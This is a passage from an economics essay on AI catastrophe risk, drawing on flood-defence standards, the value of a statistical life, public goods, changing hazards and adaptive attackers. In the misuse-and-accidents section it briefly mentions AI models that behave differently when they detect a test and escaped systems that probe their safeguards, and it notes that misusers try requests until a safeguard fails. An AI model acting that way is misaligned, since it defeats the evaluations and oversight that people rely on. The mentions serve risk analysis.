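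The $60,000 column closely follows a formula in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt 2020), which gives $48,600 for removing a 1% risk. Hammitt doubts that a household would pay this much. American households with incomes of about $60,000 spend $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food, so paying it would mean giving up nearly everything else. Perhaps people will spend at most a fixed share of their income, say 20%, on health and safety, however large the risk. The formula also assumes that the value of a life rises in proportion to wealth. If it rises with the cube of wealth, the payment falls to $31,100.

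But people do sometimes spend nearly everything they have to stay alive. Hammitt cites a study that attributes more than 60% of US personal bankruptcies to medical spending. In a survey by Shrime and colleagues, Americans imagined that they had a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of a cure and of staying solvent. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent.

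The limit in the table applies only to payment. Under the same function, a person with $1.6 million would want about $1.5 million in compensation to accept a 10% risk and about $120 million for a 50% risk.

A whole society also can't pay the way one person can. One person can borrow against future wages because other people will lend. If everyone on Earth wanted to spend their lifetime resources this year, there would be nobody to borrow from. At $772,000 each, Americans would together pay about $260 trillion to remove a 10% risk, which is more than eight years of the country's output. They could save towards that sum if the danger were twenty years away, but they couldn't raise most of it if the danger were two years away.

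### Arguments about the value of a life during COVID-19

In the 2020 pandemic, governments had to decide quickly how much to give up to avoid a large loss of life. If preventing one death was worth $10 million, preventing 100,000 was worth $1 trillion, or nearly 5% of annual US output. One early projection was that 2.2 million Americans would die without any controls. Hammitt examined whether $10 million was the right value and found arguments for both higher and lower ones.

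Three arguments favour a lower value. The first is the size of the risk. 2.2 million deaths is an average risk of 7 in 1,000, or about 4% for the roughly 55 million Americans aged 65 and over if most of the deaths were among them. The second is the victims' age. Economic models give a 40-year-old's life about two to twelve times the value of a 75-year-old's, but surveys find much smaller differences. Of 26 good surveys in one review, 14 found that values were lower for older people, typically by 20% to 35%, and the other 12 found no decline. The third is lost income, since people pay less for safety when they are poorer. Hammitt thinks a short slump matters little, because a person's wish to survive depends mostly on the years after it, and governments can borrow to spread the cost.

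However, COVID-19 was new, frightening and hard to predict. The closest evidence comes from Taiwan during the 2003 SARS epidemic, when about 1,500 people said how much they would pay for a hypothetical vaccine. Their answers implied a value of $3 million to $12 million per statistical life. Two years earlier, a similar survey about fatal lung diseases from air pollution had given $1.5 million to $2.2 million. Hammitt asks whether the higher figures reflect considered judgment or panic. The same doubt would apply to any survey about AI taken just after a serious incident.

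The argument from age doesn't apply to AI, because extinction would kill people of every age. The argument from income could support a lower or higher willingness to pay for safety, since a depression would lower it and an AI boom that made people richer would raise it. The argument from the size of the risk matters more for AI than it did for COVID-19 if everyone's chance of death is several percent, as some forecasters think.

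In the standard model, a person cares only about their own chance of dying, so they would pay the same to avoid a 1% risk of a fatal car crash as a 1% risk of human extinction. Hammitt notes that this changes if people's enjoyment of life depends on whether others survive. A parent may well pay more to prevent a disaster that would also kill their children, but the $10 million includes no separate amount for that.

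### Two catastrophes at once

Even a correct value for averting one global catastrophe can be misleading, because paying to avert it leaves less money for averting others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) illustrates this with two disasters, each certain to halve future consumption unless averted. Consumption (C) is 1 today, and wellbeing is again −1 ÷ C, summed over today and the future.

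1. If people do nothing, both disasters strike and future consumption is a quarter. Total wellbeing is −1 − 4, or −5.
2. If they avert one, future consumption is a half, and total wellbeing before the cost is −1 − 2, or −3. They could give up 40% of consumption in both periods before they were as badly off as with doing nothing, because −3 ÷ 0.6 is −5.
3. If they avert both, wellbeing before the cost is −2, and they could give up 60%, because −2 ÷ 0.4 is −5.

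People would pay 40% to avert either disaster while the other still threatens, but 60% rather than 80% to avert both. If there were only one disaster, they would pay 33% to avert it. They would pay more when a second disaster threatens because it would leave them poorer, and extra consumption is worth more to poorer people.

Suppose averting each of two disasters costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since the 40% benefit exceeds the 35% cost. But wellbeing is −4.62 if people avert one disaster and −4.73 if they avert both, so they should avert one and accept the other. Martin and Pindyck also construct a case with three disasters where the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best choice is to avert only the other two.

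This doesn't arise for ordinary protection. Martin and Pindyck say a project such as a dam against local flooding is small enough to judge separately, unless a country has a great many such projects. An AI safety programme of $1 billion a year is also small enough. A programme that took 15.8% of GDP, as in Jones's baseline, would not be, and its supporters would have to compare it with spending the same money against pandemics or nuclear war.

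The 2015 example concerns lost consumption, but an AI catastrophe would kill people. Martin and Pindyck (2019) convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They value a statistical life at seven times lifetime consumption, which is an average estimate. With the same utility function, one person's death counts as much as an 87.5% fall in that person's consumption, and a pandemic that killed 5% of the population would be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. They conclude that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption every year to avert pandemics. An earlier draft, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin 2017), warns that averting a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change.

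Martin and Pindyck's method isn't suitable for extinction. It would treat the death of everyone as equivalent to an 87.5% fall in everyone's consumption, so a disaster that killed nobody but cut everyone's consumption by 90% would count as worse than extinction. Martin and Pindyck also assume that someone survives to inherit what the dead leave behind.

Two risks of death interact differently from two risks of poverty. In the utility function with lifetime resources of $1.6 million, a person would pay $772,000 to remove a 10% risk of extinction from AI. An unrelated 10% risk of extinction doesn't change that amount, because it lowers the chance of survival by the same proportion whether they pay or not. But they would pay only $1.17 million to remove both risks, less than twice as much, because the first payment leaves them poorer.

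### Paying to avoid extinction

In *the economics of p doom*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate what a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction from AI. Depending on growth and patience, the answer is between 69% and nearly 100% of the world's consumption, every year, for ever. With logarithmic utility, their equations for this case reduce to

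share of consumption = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g ÷ r))

where p is the risk, g is the growth rate that safe AI would bring, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. C is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life would be worth no more than death. Their results imply that C is about 47,000, which is what one gets by measuring consumption per person in dollars a year and setting that level at $1. The table shows the effect of raising it to $1,000.

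| Growth and discount rate | Life worth nothing at $1 a year | At $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 66% | 32% |
| 5% growth, 5% discount rate | 69% | 38% |
| 30% growth, 3% discount rate | 87% | 75% |

So the lowest published figure comes mostly from the assumed level of consumption at which life is worth nothing, and much of the higher figures comes from assumed growth. Giving up 87% of consumption would also be less harsh in this model than it sounds, because with consumption growing at 30% a year, people would be back to today's standard of living in about seven years.

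With no growth and a 5% discount rate, a threshold of $1 a year implies a value of a statistical life close to the usual $10 million, though the threshold itself looks absurd. A $1,000 threshold implies only about $3.6 million. The 66% in the table is therefore roughly what follows from the ordinary value of a life after accounting for what people can afford. It is large because a 10% risk of death is very large. For a 1% risk of immediate extinction, the same equation with no growth gives about 10%.

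Logarithmic utility also assumes the least risk aversion of the cases for which Growiec and Prettner report willingness to pay. Most of the estimates they cite suggest that people are more risk-averse than this, in which case the planner would give up almost all consumption or refuse to build the technology. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they estimate humanity's attitude to extinction from how individuals treat risks to their own consumption. A person might accept some risk of dying because their children would live on, but that reason no longer applies if everyone dies together.

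Growiec and Prettner conclude that current spending on AI safety is far too low, but their figures are the most that protection could be worth. They assume the payment removes the risk completely, and they don't estimate how much safety a given sum would buy. They also don't say who would collect the money. In a related case, where AI would otherwise be certain to cause extinction after 100 years, they put the American share at $17.3 trillion a year if countries paid in proportion to their consumption.

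### Who would pay

A Dutch water authority taxes the people behind its dikes, so they can't refuse to pay, but no authority can tax everyone who would benefit from preventing an AI catastrophe. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far economists' idea of a public good fits AI safety. A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual result, that each actor has an incentive to rely on others' safety spending.

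That incentive is stronger for larger countries. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If people value a statistical life at $10 million, that cut is worth $100 to each of them. The United States would gain $34 billion and could sensibly pay for the whole programme. Shulman and Thornley similarly found that American benefits alone can justify some spending. A rich country of 5 million people would gain only $500 million. Sixty such countries would together gain $30 billion, but none would pay $10 billion by itself.

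Even a country that gains from acting alone will do too little if it counts only its own citizens' losses. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, Americans account for about a quarter of the world's willingness to pay. In van Dantzig's formula, the best failure probability for a dike is inversely proportional to the loss from a flood. If AI safety spending worked like dike height, the United States would stop adding to it when the removable risk was still four times what a world government would accept.

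### Weakest link, best shot or sum of efforts

This assumes that every country's spending adds to a common total. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other public goods work differently. In his example, as Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant of the low-lying island of Anarchia builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so that dike determines how well the whole island is protected.

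Suppose two islanders can each build a dike at a cost of 1, and each gains 2 if both build, for a net gain of 1. If only one builds, both are flooded, so the builder loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Neither can benefit from the other's dike without building one too. Each should build if they expect the other to, and the main danger is that neither builds because each doubts the other.

The opposite case is a best-shot good, where only the largest effort counts. The research group AI Impacts (2016) gives defence against large asteroids as an example, since one country can deflect an asteroid for everybody. With the same cost and benefit, one islander would build and gain 1 and the other would do nothing and gain 2, so each has reason to wait for the other. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of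 Public Goods* and, as predicted, found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods.

Brooks objects that the island doesn't fit the model. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. The more cautious one can build a dike across the middle and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. Protecting the whole island then takes five lengths of dike instead of four, but the lowest dike needn't determine everyone's safety. Real dikes often work this way. The Dutch, for example, have divided much of their country into separately protected areas with different standards.

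AI fits the weakest-link model better than dikes do in one respect. Although a country can protect its own banks and power stations against AI-assisted hacking, it cannot keep out an uncontrollable AI system, or a pandemic, that starts abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere, so even competitors have an interest in sharing some safety research and information.

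Precautions by other developers still reduce the risk when one developer is careless. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If nine of them cut their risk to 0.1% and the tenth does nothing, the total falls to 1.9%, more than half of it from the tenth. Economists call such cases weaker-link goods, as distinct from weakest-link goods, where only the smallest effort counts. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that countries can set up agreements on weaker-link goods that each country has reason to keep.

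Safety research is closer to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control advanced AI and publishes it, everyone can use it, although finding it may first require many smaller discoveries. A large country could fund this research by itself, and others would be tempted to contribute nothing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) instead proposes a jointly funded international project with exceptional computing power and access to the most advanced models.

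Even when research produces a control method, it protects people only if developers apply it. The island model is too optimistic here because an islander who neglects the dike only saves money, while a developer who neglects safety may also win a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model of such a race by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of finishing first, so the others cut theirs too.

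In the island game, this amounts to a prize for being the only one who doesn't build. If the prize is 1.5, an islander whose neighbour builds gets 1 from building and 1.5 from not building. Whatever the other does, each is now better off not building, so both end up with nothing. To solve this, the islanders would need to remove the prize or penalise whoever takes it, and more money for research would do neither.

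### Fallout, shared rivers and US–China talks

Established hazards cross borders too. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached much of Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it before the Soviet government announced the accident. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that requires countries to report such accidents promptly. The European Union later made closing some Soviet-designed reactors a condition of membership for Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia. It helped pay for the closures, so rich countries were in effect paying to shut down their neighbours' least safe reactors.

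Countries that share a river can also pay each other directly for flood protection. Under a treaty that took effect in 1964, Canada built three dams in the basin of the Columbia River, which flows into the United States. The United States paid Canada about $64 million for sixty years of flood protection, and Canada received half of the extra electricity the dams made possible. Only two governments had to agree, and each could see whether the other had kept its promise.

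So AI differs from the older hazards partly in degree. Extinction would affect every country, but few countries can build the most advanced AI, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. Blomquist and colleagues add that broad cooperation shouldn't weaken the accountability of the developers and states with the most power over the outcome.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel resembles the convention that followed Chernobyl. In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions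 made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

None of this commits either country to spend money. An incident channel costs little and benefits both sides, so it should be about as easy to sustain as the dikes in the two-islander game. A promise to develop AI more slowly or more carefully would be harder to keep because the two countries are racing. The United States could see whether Canada had built its dams, but neither the United States nor China can easily check how carefully the other's companies train their models.

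## Hazards that change over time

Under the Columbia River Treaty, the United States paid Canada for sixty years of flood protection. A deal that long makes sense only if the dams will last and the river will keep flooding in much the same way. Yearly protection standards depend on the same conditions: a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of flooding suits a dike that stands for decades against a slowly changing sea. AI systems, however, change from year to year, and much of their danger may come at a single moment.

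### Yearly and one-time risks

A one-time risk comes from a single transition, such as the arrival of very capable AI. It can be compared with a yearly risk only if both cover the same period. If the chance of a flood is p each year, the chance of at least one flood in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 0.1% over ten years and 1% over a century.

Suppose very capable AI arrives within ten years and brings a one-time 1% risk of catastrophe. The risk for that decade is then ten times what the dike standard allows. Over a century, the two risks are equal if AI poses no further danger once it has arrived safely.

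Developers could meet a yearly limit on a one-time risk without making anyone safer. If they took a hundred years instead of ten to build the same AI, with the same 1% risk of catastrophe, the average yearly risk would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and meet the limit. Taking longer would not help them meet a limit on the total risk, which would still be 1%.

The gap is also smaller in money than in yearly probability. At 2% interest, permanently removing a yearly flood risk of 1 in 10,000 is worth 0.0001 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5%, of the damage from one flood. Removing a one-time 1% risk of the same damage, spread evenly over the next ten years, is worth about 0.9% of that damage after discounting. The one-time risk is about ten times the flood risk in each of those years, but it justifies only about 1.8 times the spending because the dike keeps protecting people after the ten years end.

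### A hazard that doubles every year

The risk from AI could also grow. The table shows a hazard that starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every year.

| Year | Chance in that year | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1 in 1,250 | 0.15% |
| 7 | 1 in 156 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 20 | 9.9% |

Suppose a hazard has a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster in its first year, which meets the safety standard, and that chance doubles every year. Over ten years the total risk is about 10%, roughly a hundred times that of a hazard that stays at 0.01% a year, and half of it comes from the tenth year. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the chance doubles every two years instead, the ten-year total is only about 0.75%.

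A town could keep up with such a hazard by raising its dike every year. In the earlier dike example, halving the chance of a flood takes another 21 cm and €21 million, so the town would have to spend that much each year. The yearly cost stays constant while the hazard grows exponentially, because each extra centimetre cuts the risk by the same proportion. AI safety spending would work this way only if each year's spending cut the remaining risk by a constant share, and nobody has measured whether it does.

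### The argument over stationarity

Flood hazards also change, though far more slowly. Engineers have traditionally assumed stationarity, which means that the statistics of the process that produces floods will be the same in the future as in the past record. A stationary river can still have extreme years, as long as their probability stays the same.

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that climate change has made it unsafe to plan water systems on the default assumption that past patterns of variability will continue. If they are right, even a perfect analysis of the past record gives the wrong flood probability for a dike that has to last until 2080. Rainfall estimates for dams have the same problem, which is why the National Academies' proposed definition of probable maximum precipitation refers to a specified climate period.

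In their reply, *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards: Stationarity is Immortal!*, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) accept that the environment is changing but think an engineer should add a trend to a flood model only if it has a known cause with a predictable effect. Documented urban growth in a river basin would qualify. (So might a record of gas extraction for the earthquakes around Groningen, in the Netherlands.) Without such a cause, the extra parameters make the estimate less certain. If the trend is based on unreliable climate projections, it can also add bias, and a stationary model may do better.

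They would treat unpredictable change as extra randomness. Suppose a river's yearly peak varies around an average with a standard deviation of 30 cm, and that average itself varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 40 cm. The combined standard deviation is √(30² + 40²) = 50 cm, so the engineer can use a stationary model with that value.

In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) agree that every model needs a stationary random part and that a trend adds uncertainty, but they argue that this uncertainty is not a reason to leave the trend out. Some of their critics suggest allowing for more randomness in the future than in the past. That is also a change in the statistics, so the two sides disagree mostly about terminology on this point.

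Their stronger argument concerns the danger of missing a real trend. Suppose a river's yearly peaks rise by 5 mm a year and otherwise vary like those at the hypothetical gauge, with a scale of 0.3 m. After fifty years the peaks are 25 cm higher on average, and the chance of overtopping a given dike is 2.3 times what it was. Yet a standard significance test on those fifty peaks would detect the trend only about a quarter of the time, so failing to find a trend is poor evidence that there isn't one.

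Milly and colleagues also point out that climate change is happening only once, on our only planet, so nobody can learn from earlier cases. The same is true of very capable AI. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis recommend falling back on careful analysis of past data, but this is much less useful for AI because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to analyse. Milly and colleagues admit that they haven't found a replacement for stationarity either.

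### How engineers plan for a changing hazard

One response is to limit the risk over a structure's whole life. A dike whose chance of failing stays at the standard of 1 in 10,000 per year has a 0.5% chance of failing in fifty years. On the river with rising peaks, the same dike has a 0.78% chance. Building it 13 cm higher brings that back to 0.5%. The yearly risk then starts at about 1 in 15,600 and ends at about 1 in 6,800, so the dike is safer than the yearly standard at first and less safe later.

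Another option is to build in stages. The town needs to add 25 cm to stay within the standard for all fifty years. Adding all of it now costs €25 million. Adding half now and half in 25 years costs about €20 million in today's money at 2% interest, and the town can skip the second half if the peaks stop rising. Staging is worthwhile as long as starting work a second time costs less than about €8 million.

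Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026) calls for reserving space along all the large Dutch waters so that flood defences can be strengthened later. It also calls for the country to start preparing for the end of the storm surge barriers' working lives, which it projects for the second half of the century.

The third response is reassessment. According to ENW's *Bouwwerk hoogwaterbescherming*, the Netherlands assessed all its main flood defences every six years until 2023. Since then, a water authority has had to reassess a defence whenever there is reason to revise the last judgment, and at least every twelve years. The rules in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2023) also require more frequent assessment if observed changes call for it.

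The government also reviews the standards themselves every twelve years. In a January letter to parliament, the infrastructure ministry wrote that the latest review had found no reason to change most of them, but that 36 stretches of dike might need a new standard (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026). It plans to relax the standard for two stretches along the Waal, a branch of the Rhine, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000 a year. One stretch on the island of Terschelling would go from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100.

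The Dutch can relax some flood standards even as the sea rises because they base them on the harm a flood would do. Newer simulations show that floods would kill fewer people in some places than experts thought in 2017, and some of the old assumptions about evacuation were too pessimistic. A higher sea does not change the permitted probability of flooding, but it makes meeting that standard more expensive.

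These revisions are slow. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat reported the outcome of the review in January 2025. In a June 2026 letter, *Stand van zaken normering primaire keringen*, it described unrest on the islands and promised to weigh further evidence at the end of 2026 before changing the law. A relaxed standard would remove most of the case for a planned dike project on the island of Schiermonnikoog.

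Construction is even slower. By January 2026, after ten years of joint work, the state and the water authorities had brought 230 km of the 1,400 km of dike that needs strengthening up to standard. At that pace the rest would take another fifty years, but the deadline is 2050.

Climate change also affects the total budget. *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Netherlands spends about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation. The delta commissioner, who oversees the Delta Programme, wants at least 2% and says that even this won't prevent all the damage. The programme reviews its course every six years, and most recently concluded that continuing on the present course is not an option (Nationaal Deltaprogramma, *Herijking Deltaprogramma*, 2025).

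Anyone using Dutch flood spending as a benchmark for AI has to choose a year, because the Netherlands may soon need to spend twice as large a share of its income to keep the same limit on a person's risk of drowning.

### How long an AI safeguard lasts

Nobody has measured how fast the risk of an AI catastrophe is growing. Researchers can measure AI capability, but even that is getting harder. Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that benchmarks increasingly suffer from saturation, meaning that models score near the top and the test can no longer show which is better. The ransomware model of Murray and colleagues has this limit built in, because it cannot measure progress beyond its hardest test problem.

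Risk also doesn't rise in proportion to capability, since AI can help defenders as well as attackers. Jackson and colleagues add that an improvement in the underlying technology can suddenly make some kinds of harm more likely. Doubling every year is therefore an illustration and could be too high or too low.

The value of a safeguard depends on how fast the hazard changes. Suppose a safeguard keeps removing nine-tenths of the risk as the hazard grows. After 3.3 doublings, the remaining risk is back to its original level. With yearly doubling, that takes about three years and four months. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, the flood risk behind a dike raised by 70 cm takes 140 years to return to its original level. The safeguard is still worth having at that point, since the risk would be ten times higher without it.

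A safeguard can also fail outright, because a new model has an ability the safeguard wasn't designed to control or because attackers have found a way round it. At 2% interest, a safeguard that prevents $100 million of expected losses a year is worth $5 billion if it works forever, but only about $196 million if it stops working after two years. Faster progress in AI can therefore raise the total risk while lowering the amount worth paying for a particular safeguard.

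This favours methods that carry over from one model to the next. There is some evidence that such methods exist, since the ones Chen and colleagues' AI agents found also helped on larger models. A fix that has to be redone for every new model is more like sandbags than a dike, and a government should budget for it as a running cost.

The timing of the spending also matters. If the hazard doubles every year, a safeguard that lasts two years covers a total risk of 0.03% in the first two years and 7.7% in the last two, so it does about 250 times as much good in the last two. But a government can't count on buying it late, because researchers may need years to develop it and nobody knows when the dangerous years will come.

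A sensible compromise is to spend early on things that take a long time to build and last, such as trained specialists, good tests and the legal power to inspect AI companies, and to delay most spending on short-lived defences until they are needed. Reserving land beside a dike follows the same logic, because it costs far less than building the dike and the later work may be impossible without it.

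### Rules that name capabilities

The Dutch standard sets a flood probability and lets the water authority decide how to meet it. When the sea rises, the standard still makes sense, but the authority has to do more to meet it. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly name dangerous capabilities instead of setting a probability. Jackson and colleagues note that these frameworks often rely on fixed benchmarks to show when a model has such a capability.

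A list of capabilities can go out of date in several ways. A model may become dangerous in a way that nobody listed, which is fairly likely when its abilities are so open-ended. A saturated benchmark can show that a model has crossed the threshold but not by how much. The risk may also change without a new model. Jackson and colleagues assess whole AI systems, including the tools and interfaces around a model, so giving an old model access to new software could require a new assessment.

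Thresholds can also become too strict. If hospitals and power companies fix the flaws that a certain level of hacking skill could exploit, a model with that skill poses less danger than it would have when the AI company set the threshold. A good review sometimes relaxes a standard, as happened with the Waal dikes, and the islanders' reaction shows that this can be unpopular even when the experts agree on the method.

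Twelve years between reviews would be far too long for a hazard that doubles yearly, because its probability would grow from 1 in 10,000 a year to about 40% a year in that time. To stop it from more than doubling between reviews, regulators would have to review it every year. The Dutch rule for reassessing dikes is easier to adapt to AI than the rule for reviewing standards, because events as well as the calendar can trigger a reassessment. An AI regulator could similarly require a new assessment after a large jump in test scores, a serious incident or the release of a new tool.

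### Attackers who choose their targets

Terrorists and criminals can switch to a less protected target, so protecting one place may increase the danger elsewhere. Raising a town's dike doesn't send a storm to another coast, though a higher dike on one bank of a river can push more water towards the other.

The US Department of Homeland Security used to estimate terrorism risk much as engineers estimate the risk from storms, by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. The National Research Council objected in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) that these three depend on one another, because an intelligent attacker looks for targets that are both vulnerable and valuable. The council judged only the department's risk analyses for natural disasters good enough to support decisions.

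*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how the storm method can waste money. In its example, an attacker has two possible plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can afford to protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths to 200,000 at each.

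The attacker wants only to succeed, so someone using the storm method would predict an attack on B and spend all the money there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries plan A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The table gives the expected deaths.

| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate B |
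|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can't investigate, defending B is the best choice. If the attacker can investigate, splitting the money saves 576,000 lives compared with no defence, while defending B saves 540,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the defender wrongly assumed that the attacker would act on the same information.

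This attacker ignores the defences. The storm method would do worse against an attacker who considered them and wanted to kill as many people as possible. With B heavily defended, plan A would kill 300,000 people on average and plan B only 60,000, so the attacker would switch to A. Protecting both lightly would limit the expected toll to 120,000.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) gives a more general result. A defender with a limited budget should concentrate it on the sites where it does the most good if the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an opponent. Neither rule matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to risk.

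Attackers can also use the risk assessment. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The middle one is now the most likely attack, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker responded to it.

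Information can also help the defender, since attackers who learn about strong countermeasures may give up. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can investigate both plans will call off the attack if neither would work, so an attack is 72% likely instead of certain. Brown and Cox count this as an advantage, but it doesn't make a successful attack any less likely. The chance of a successful attack is 72% whether the attacker can investigate one plan or both, and 60% if the attacker can investigate neither.

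Airport security provides some evidence that attackers switch methods. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime research, describes an analysis of five studies in which tighter airport security led to about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period studied. Four of the five used data from 1968 to 1988, so the figure may not hold for today's airports.

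If attackers switch to other targets, the same spending prevents fewer deaths. Suppose a Homeland Security rule has to prevent 100 deaths a year to justify its cost. If half of the attacks it stopped happened elsewhere instead, with the same death toll, it would have to stop attacks that would have killed 200 people a year.

### Misuse and accidents need different spending

The same reasoning applies to people who misuse AI. They can choose among AI services as well as victims, and they can often test a safeguard with little effort by trying different requests until one works. Someone who can download a model can experiment with it in private. In Brown and Cox's terms, such attackers can investigate many of their options before they act.

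Suppose a criminal could use any of ten companies' models, each of which gives a planned attack a 10% chance of success. Nine companies improve their safeguards and cut the chance to 1%. If the criminal moves to the tenth company, the chance is still 10%, so the nine companies' spending has achieved nothing against this criminal. If half of such criminals are too unskilled or impatient to switch, the average chance of success falls to 5.5%.

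If nine out of ten developers are careful, they remove most of the danger of accidental loss of control, but not most of the danger of misuse. Spending on one company's precautions can therefore be worthwhile against loss of control even where it isn't against misuse. The best investment against misuse may be to help the least careful company or the most exposed targets.

The older hazards also include both accidents and attacks. A dam can fail because of a flood or sabotage, and a reactor operator has to plan for both pump failures and intruders. Flood records and pump failure rates help estimate only the risk of accidents. An AI system that has escaped human control might look for weaknesses in its safeguards, so loss of control can resemble an attack once it has begun. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, so inspecting them is less reliable than inspecting a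 pump or a dike.

### The levee effect

People can also respond to protection. Once a dike makes low-lying land safer, more people build there, so a flood that gets past the dike does more damage. Geographers call this the levee effect.

Suppose a new dike cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and a flood would do €1 billion of damage. The expected loss falls from €10 million a year to €1 million. If the town behind the dike then grows until a flood would do €10 billion of damage, ten times as much as before, the expected loss returns to €10 million a year. Under van Dantzig's rule, the town should now raise the dike again, which may attract still more people.

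The dike may still have been worth building. People moved there because the land was useful to them, and what they gained should be counted. The error is to calculate the dike's benefit as though nobody would move. The Dutch standards partly avoid this error by counting expected growth in population and wealth up to 2050. The infrastructure ministry also treats land-use planning and evacuation as separate layers of protection, since a dike can always fail.

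AI safeguards could have a similar effect. If a safeguard halves the chance that an AI system fails badly, and hospitals, banks and power companies respond by entrusting it with three times as much, the expected loss rises by half. Their response may be reasonable, because a more reliable system is more useful. But an economist who values the safeguard at today's level of use will overestimate how much it reduces the danger, and the error will grow as people hand over more tasks because they believe the system is safe.

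## Hazards created by companies

A hospital that hands more tasks to an AI system chooses the extra risk and gets something in return, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill make no such choice. The Institute for Law & AI describes the primary market failure in AI as developers and their customers getting most of the benefit while third parties bear most of the risk. Storm surges don't raise this problem, because nobody causes them for profit. But companies do run dams, reactors and gas fields for profit, and governments have had to decide what those companies owe the people nearby.

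### Payment and compensation

Using willingness to pay assumes that people have to buy their safety. If they already have a right to it, a company that endangers them should have to pay for their consent, and the relevant figure is willingness to accept, the least compensation they would take for bearing the risk.

Experimenters often measure the gap by giving some people a coffee mug and asking what they would sell it for, then asking others what they would pay for one. Sellers usually want much more than buyers offer. Horowitz and McConnell's *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* found that willingness to accept was around seven times willingness to pay on average. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found an average ratio of 3.3 across all goods, 5.1 for health and safety, and 6.2 for environmental goods. It also found that hypothetical questions don't fully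 explain the gap. For healthcare alone, the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1.9.

If a ratio of five applied to AI, the programme that cuts every American's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1.7 trillion, compared with $340 billion at the usual value of a statistical life.

Part of the gap arises because people can't pay more than they have but can ask for any amount. Suppose a person with resources W gets satisfaction of 1 − k ÷ W if they live and none if they die. More money always increases their satisfaction a little, but it never reaches 1. The table shows the results for someone with $1.6 million, with k set to give the usual $10 million per statistical life.

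| Risk of death | Would pay to remove it | Would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $94,000 | $108,000 |
| 10% | $615,000 | $3.6 million |
| 14% | $747,000 | No sum is enough |

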